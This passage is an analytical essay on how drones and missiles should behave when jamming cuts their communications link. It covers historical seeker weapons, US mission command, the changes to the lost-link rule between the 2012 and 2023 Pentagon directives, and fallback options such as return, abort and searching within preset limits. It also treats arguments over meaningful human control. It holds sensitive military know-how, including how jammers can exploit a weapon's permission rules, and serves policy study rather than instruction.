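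| Put a controller closer | A person can update or cancel the attack | The observer or relay has to survive near the enemy |
| Abort when the link fails | No attack on an object that nobody chose | Wasted weapons, and a reward for jamming |
| Send a crewed aircraft or submarine | A person at the scene decides | Lives at risk, and few platforms to lose |

Attacking only fixed targets can still be effective against mobile forces, because an invasion fleet has to load at ports and launchers need depots and bridges. But such attacks are no use against a fleet that has already sailed.

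Placing the controller closer to the weapon has worked in tests. In January 2015 a surveillance aircraft sent a moving ship's position to a control centre in California, which passed updated data to a Tomahawk in flight, and the missile hit the ship. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) takes this account from the missile's manufacturer. The account doesn't mention anyone jamming the link or shooting at the aircraft, both of which China would do.

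When weapons abort after losing their links, the number an attacker must launch depends on how often links fail. If a share p of them fail, the attacker has to launch 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as many weapons to get the same number through. That is 25 per cent more if one link in five fails, twice as many if half fail, and ten times as many if nine in ten fail. No navy could afford to launch ten times as many missiles when each costs millions of dollars. But a missile that aborts its attack need not always be wasted. The Block IV Tomahawk can store 15 alternative targets, according to NAVAIR, so one that lost track of a ship could in principle attack a fixed target on land instead, if its designers allowed it to do so without a link.

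Crewed platforms are the most capable alternative, but they are also the one commanders are least willing to lose. The US team, for example, kept its submarines out of the northern strait. Aircrews can fire radar-homing missiles from a distance, but DOT&E's *AARGM-ER* found too little data for even a preliminary assessment of how effective the US Navy's new one is.

Each of these alternatives has drawbacks, and in the worst conditions all of them may fail together. A navy with no observer near the fleet, no working satellites and no submarines to spare has to choose between a missile that searches for its own target and no attack. The argument from jamming is most persuasive in this case. Even then, the missile would only need to look for certain classes of warship, in a stated area, for a stated number of minutes.

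### Weapons that searched before modern AI

The American Fido torpedo found German submarines by their sound in 1943. The CAPTOR mine and the first anti-ship Tomahawk followed within four decades, and Harpy has been homing in on radars since the early 1990s. This history supports the advocates of autonomy in one respect, because it shows that the military need is real: navies and air forces wanted such weapons long before anyone had an AI product to sell them.

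In most other respects, the history limits how far the argument applies, because jamming was not the main reason for any of these weapons. CAPTOR had to work under water. The anti-ship Tomahawk flew beyond the view of any sensor on its ship, and American submarine doctrine ruled out the Soviet method of having aircraft send the missile updates. Radars switch off too quickly for an operator to help much. These problems don't get worse as jamming improves, and better radios would solve only some of them.

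The weapons also had very little freedom. Work says US designers restricted autonomous weapons to specific classes of target, in an assigned area and for an authorised time. He defends the weapons with these limits, and argues that requiring a person to supervise every step would be unrealistic. Despite the limits, the Pentagon turned down LOCAAS, and the Navy converted its anti-ship Tomahawks into missiles for fixed targets on land. When the Navy later adapted Tomahawks to attack ships again, it added a datalink before it added a seeker.

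Modern recognition software could make the old weapons more accurate, which would answer some of the objections that ended their use. It could also be used to expand what a weapon may look for, from radars to vehicles to people. In either case, a weapon without a link has to find its target unaided, but that doesn't determine how many kinds of target it should look for.

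## How armed forces plan for lost communications

Armies lost contact with their own units long before they had drones, and they have established ways of coping. A commander who expects the radio to fail explains the operation's purpose, decides in advance what subordinates may do without asking, and gives them other ways to communicate. Remotely operated machines can't keep fighting when cut off, as soldiers can, so an obvious remedy is to give the machines orders in advance too.

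### Intent, delegated authority and backup links

The US Army calls its approach mission command. Under its 2019 manual, ADP 6-0, commanders state the purpose of an operation and the result they want, known as the commander's intent, and leave much of the method to subordinates. For example, if a company is told to hold a bridge so that a brigade can cross at dawn, it knows to find another crossing if the radio fails and the bridge collapses. It might not know to do this if its orders were only to hold the bridge. NATO's main doctrine, AJP-01, also adopts mission command.

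Armed forces delegate authority in advance so that subordinates know what they may do when they cannot reach a commander. Air defence crews use a simple form of this called weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" a crew fires only in self-defence or on a direct order, under "weapons tight" only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not identified as friendly. A commander can decide beforehand which status applies if the crew loses contact. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower went much further, authorising some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him.

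US forces organize backup communications in a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods in order. A unit flying strike drones might start with Starlink and live video, then switch to a mesh radio, then a slow link for still pictures and approvals, and finally a broadcast that the drone can receive but not answer.

Backup communication methods help only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four links fails independently on 30 per cent of flights, all four fail on fewer than 1 per cent. But if a single cause, such as GPS jamming, also disables all four on one flight in ten, the figure rises to almost 11 per cent. Adding a fifth link with the same weakness would hardly lower it.

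Russian and Chinese forces have a weaker tradition of acting without orders. *The Russian Way of War* (2016), by the US Army analysts Lester Grau and Charles Bartles, explains that Russian junior officers rely on battle drills, which their troops rehearse until they need few orders. A unit that has lost contact can still complete a drill, but its officers have had less practice in replacing one that no longer fits the situation. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, described in 2019 how Chinese military newspapers had complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. These complaints are self-criticism meant to improve training, so they are a poor guide to how Chinese units would perform in a war.

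### How far delegation carries over to machines

Russian battle drills are more like computer programs than American mission command is. Software can follow instructions whose conditions a sensor can check, such as an area, a time limit or a radar's frequency, but it can't yet be trusted to act on the purpose behind them, as mission command requires of subordinates.

Suppose a commander sends a platoon to stop lorries from supplying a garrison, and the garrison surrenders an hour after the radio fails. If the soldiers see white flags, they will stop shooting at lorries. A drone sent instead, with instructions to attack anything on a stretch of road that matches a description of military lorries for two hours, will carry on because the lorries still match.

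A person can also refuse to fire a weapon. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's disputed account, the captain wanted to fire it, but another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

But people who are cut off from communications also make fatal mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider view of the airspace that might have revealed the error. They had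 little information besides the software's classification, which is all a weapon has when it searches for targets without a link.

A fault in recognition software affects every drone that carries it, whereas one lieutenant's bad judgement affects one platoon. However, an army can test the software thousands of times before a war, which it can't do with a lieutenant. Delegation to people is therefore a good precedent for giving a machine narrow instructions that engineers can test, but a poor one for leaving a machine to decide what its commander would have wanted.

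### The lost-link rule of 2012

The first version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, drafted by a working group that Scharre led (Scharre, 2023), required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A tester could check compliance by cutting the link and watching whether the weapon selected and engaged new targets. The department made only administrative changes when it amended the directive in May 2017, and the rule stayed the same.

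The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) drops the earlier version's rule for a weapon that has lost its link. Its policy section and review guidelines contain no other specific instruction for that situation.

This changes less than it seems to, because the old rule was one of the conditions for skipping a special review, not a complete ban. A weapon that didn't meet the conditions needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding.

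The 2023 directive has a similar effect by different means. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone that waits for an operator's choice while the link works, but searches for its own targets once the link fails, has such a mode, so it needs senior approval twice unless one of the exemptions for defensive or non-lethal weapons applies. The two-mode weapon that Swope recommends would normally need this approval.

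The most important thing the 2023 directive dropped was a clear design rule from 2012. Suppose a drone is following a lorry that its operator marked, the link fails, and the tracker switches to a similar lorry. The 2012 rule would have required designers to prevent that switch. The 2023 directive classes it as a failure, a term that explicitly includes the effects of jamming and poor communications. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which the glossary distinguishes from avoiding all risk by never engaging. Officials therefore have to weigh the danger of attacking the wrong lorry against the value of the attack.

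The 2023 version also exempts more weapons whose supervision may depend on a link. In 2012, supervised autonomous weapons were exempt from the senior review if they defended an installation with people in it, or were aboard the crewed platform they defended. The exemption now also covers weapons that defend an installation or a crewed platform over a network, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as long as they target only objects. A sailor beside a Phalanx gun can stop it without a radio, but someone supervising a gun on an uncrewed boat needs a link to do so. If jamming cuts that link, the weapon loses the supervision that justified its exemption, and the directive doesn't specify what it should do next.

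Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch agreed that it did not radically change the policy, but considered it an inadequate response to the risks. Their shared judgement is fair for the approval of weapons that search without a communications link, but less fair for the design of semi-autonomous weapons, because the revision removed the only explicit rule about jamming that applied to them.

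### The duty to stop

If a weapon can't complete an attack as its commander and operator intended, both versions of the Department of Defense directive require it to end the attack or involve an operator before continuing. The 2012 version applied this requirement only when the weapon couldn't finish within the intended time, and it had to end the attack or "seek additional human operator input". The 2023 version adds geographic area and other operational constraints, and replaces "seek" with "obtain".

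The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when there is no link. A weapon whose request for operator input is blocked by heavy jamming has sought that input but not obtained it. Read literally, the 2012 wording left some doubt about whether the weapon could then continue, while the 2023 wording requires it to stop.

However, losing the link does not itself trigger the duty. Suppose a commander sends a missile to search a strip of sea for a class of warship for up to 20 minutes, and the link fails in the third minute. The missile may keep searching as long as it can finish within the strip and the time limit. After 20 minutes, it needs new input to continue, which it can't get without a link.

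Jamming satellite navigation could trigger the duty earlier, because a weapon that can't determine its position can't be relied on to stay inside an area. A designer who wants to comply therefore needs backup navigation, even for a weapon that never uses a communications link.

The directive sets no maximum area or time, so the duty is only as strict as the limits that commanders choose. A limit of two weeks and an entire sea would satisfy the wording of this paragraph of the directive. However, officials reviewing a weapon must also check that its design and planned use account for the risks to anything that isn't a target. The directive also doesn't specify how the weapon should end its attack, so it might fly home, crash into the sea or disarm its warhead.

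The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the duty to stop or the separate legal review requirement, so a weapon rushed into service would still have to stay within its limits.

### The missing update and the new targeting doctrine

The June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after updating it, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July, and no reliable public report of its release had appeared by early December, so it is unknown whether the Pentagon has finished it or what it says about lost links. The most important question about a new version is whether a drone that searches for targets only after losing its link will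 still need senior approval.

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Much of that software may run far from the weapon. If it does, jamming cuts the weapon off from the software just as it would from a human operator, so replacing the operator with a distant AI system doesn't solve the problem of lost communications.

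The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how the US military decides what to attack, and approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders have to rely on Bloomberg's account, which NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The reasons quoted in Bloomberg's article for why full autonomy may become necessary are speed and adversaries' progress in AI, and the article does not mention lost communications.

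The parts of the doctrine that Bloomberg quoted don't support the argument that jamming forces weapons to become autonomous, though other parts may discuss jamming. Human monitoring makes a communications link more important, because someone who is supposed to stop a bad attack has to see it coming and get an order through in time.

The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide them. When asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future, so the two don't contradict each other, but neither specifies what a drone should do when its link fails.

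### What a weapon can do when the link fails

The designer has roughly five choices, and each gives the enemy a different reward for jamming.

| The weapon's response | What a person has already decided | What the enemy gains by jamming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return | The route home | The attack ends, but the weapon survives |
| Wait for the link | Where and how long to wait | Time to move, hide or shoot the weapon down |
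| Abort | How to end the flight safely | The attack ends and the weapon may be lost |
| Finish an approved attack | The target | Nobody can cancel or correct the attack |
| Search within preset limits | The type of target, area and time | Little, unless decoys fool the software |

Returning to base after losing communications suits an expensive aircraft. Crews of the American Reaper drone load a route for it to fly if its satellite link fails. But a weapon that must always be able to return can use only half its range on the way out, and an enemy can exploit a predictable response. In 2011 an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had captured an American RQ-170 drone by jamming its link and then feeding it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. American officials disputed this.

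Waiting works best when terrain has blocked the signal. A drone that climbs from 100 metres to 400 doubles its radio horizon from 41 to 82 km. A drone that flies into the area covered by a Garant jammer can turn round, leave in about a minute, get an operator's approval for a target, and go back in. This detour uses more fuel and gives gunners a second chance to shoot the drone down.

Aborting is the safest choice for bystanders if the weapon can disarm itself or come down in an empty area. But when a Blaze interceptor destroys itself after losing its link, its users lose the interceptor, and the incoming drone may hit its target.

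Target lock lets a weapon finish an attack that an operator has approved, and the 2012 rule allowed this. The approval, however, becomes less reliable as time passes. An operator who approves an attack on a lorry beside a barracks has seen what is near it at that moment, but two minutes later the lorry could be 2 km away in a village. Designers could give each approval an expiry time, perhaps several minutes for a parked fuel tanker in a closed depot and a few seconds for a lorry in traffic.

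Of the five responses, only searching within preset limits lets the weapon choose its target. A designer can also put the responses in order, much like a PACE plan. For example, a drone could wait two minutes for its link to return, then fly to a fixed target that its operator approved before launch, and abort if it can't get there. An army can therefore plan for jamming in detail without allowing the drone to search for a target.

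### Shrinking permissions and the sanctuary objection

Burak Oktenli proposed in 2026 that a weapon's permissions should shrink as soon as its communications degrade and return only slowly when they recover. The argument for this difference is that a weapon that wrongly keeps or regains permission may kill someone, while one that loses it needlessly may miss an opportunity. Slow recovery also stops the weapon from repeatedly losing and regaining permissions when the link is intermittent, and leaves time to confirm that the returning signal comes from its own operator.

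For example, a drone with a clear video link might attack any target its operator selects. With a poor link, it could attack only targets the operator had approved from a recent picture, and with no link, it could only finish an attack already under way. After the signal returned, it would need 30 seconds of steady contact and a new confirmation before attacking another target.

One objection to having drones stop attacking when they lose their link is that an enemy could protect a depot or a column of vehicles by putting a jammer beside it.

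Slow recovery lets a jammer keep a drone's permissions reduced without transmitting constantly. If one second of interference is enough to reduce the permissions and recovery takes 30 seconds, a jammer that transmits for one second in every 30, or about 3 per cent of the time, can keep them reduced indefinitely. It is also harder to find than one that transmits continuously. Designers could require five seconds of lost contact before the drone reduces its permissions, and the jammer would then have to transmit for about a seventh of the time. But the drone would keep its full permissions for those five seconds, which partly defeats the purpose of reducing them immediately.

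The size of the sanctuary a jammer creates depends on what the drone is allowed to do without a link. If the drone must abort, the jammer protects everything within its range. If the drone may finish approved attacks, the jammer still protects lorries that nobody has selected as targets, but not a fuel tank whose position the operator confirmed before the drone entered the jammed area.

The attacker can also strike the jammer, as the Ukrainians have done with Garant jammers. The jammer's transmissions reveal its position, so an operator can approve the attack and the drone doesn't need permission to search for a target. The enemy is then protected only as long as it can keep replacing jammers. Small jammers on vehicles are much cheaper to replace than Garants, but they protect a smaller area.

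These responses to lost communications are weakest against a large moving force, such as an invasion fleet with jammers on many of its ships. Operators may not have time to find and destroy enough jammers, and the ships won't stay where they were last seen. A commander who never lets weapons search for targets after losing their link might protect the fleet for hours at the decisive moment. The commander could let them search for warships in a stated strip of sea, but would have to give that permission before launch, when the risks to other ships are easier to assess.

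The reverse rule, under which a weapon gains permissions when its link fails, lets the enemy decide when human control ends. An army that wanted to discredit its opponent could jam a drone near a civilian convoy and film the result. Its jammers might also trigger a search by accident while protecting something else. If commanders allow searching at all, tying the permission to a place and a time is safer than granting it wherever the link fails.

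### Do preset limits amount to human control?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase, and wanted such control over "individual attacks". The US directive's requirement for appropriate human judgement is looser. A rule that a person must be able to intervene during an attack would rule out any weapon that searches for targets after losing its communications link.

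Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can keep control of weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. If people set the limits on the weapons' use and tie each launch to a specific human decision, the weapons extend those people's will and remain under their control. He distinguishes these weapons from systems to which people hand over the decision itself. He also thinks some definitions of meaningful human control are bans on autonomous weapons under another name.

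Wood compares the weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72°F controls the temperature, even though the thermostat switches the heating on and off. Wood then imagines a more advanced thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and can be adjusted only early in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. Wood argues that the owner was still in control but forgot about the colleague, which makes the fault a moral failure by the owner rather than a loss of control over the machine.

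The thermostat comparison works well for responsibility. A commander who sends a weapon to search a busy road can't blame the software if civilians there are harmed. The comparison works less well if the colleague decides to visit only after the owner has set the thermostat, because the owner forgot nothing and still can't prevent the harm. A live link is valuable in this situation because it lets people act on what they learn after launch.

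So the strength of Wood's case depends on how much can change before the weapon strikes. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive at random on an empty stretch of road at an average of six an hour. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

1 − e^(−6t)

If civilian vehicles arrive on a road at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one has arrived since the commander last checked is about 10 per cent after one minute, 63 per cent after ten minutes and nearly 100 per cent after an hour. A commander who checks the road and launches a weapon that strikes within a minute knows roughly what it will find. If it strikes an hour later, the commander is relying almost entirely on the software to tell the vehicles apart. Submerged civilian vessels almost never pass through the deep ocean, where CAPTOR mines waited for submarines, so the same preset limits could stay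 sound there for months.

Both sides can argue from the law of war. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Critics can object that a commander who has no link would not find this out. Defenders can reply that gunners have never been able to recall a shell. But a shell flies for only a minute or so, to a point that someone chose, so the comparison fits a short attack on a known target much better than a long search.

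A live link doesn't guarantee meaningful control. Wood notes that an operator may have to press a button before a weapon fires and still not understand the situation or the machine's limits. Someone who approves attacks from a small, coarse picture every few seconds, as a CODE supervisor might have had to, could know less about a target than a planner who spent a day studying a fixed site. Yet a rule that required only a working link would allow the hurried attack and prohibit the carefully planned one if the weapon had no link.

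One compromise is a weapon that searches within preset limits but can still receive a short order to stop. Commanders could then call it off if a ceasefire began or a ferry entered the area, as long as somebody was watching and the order got through. If the enemy jams the order, the weapon carries on. Designers could instead make the weapon stop unless a signal permitting it to continue arrives every few minutes, but the enemy could then end the attack by jamming that signal.
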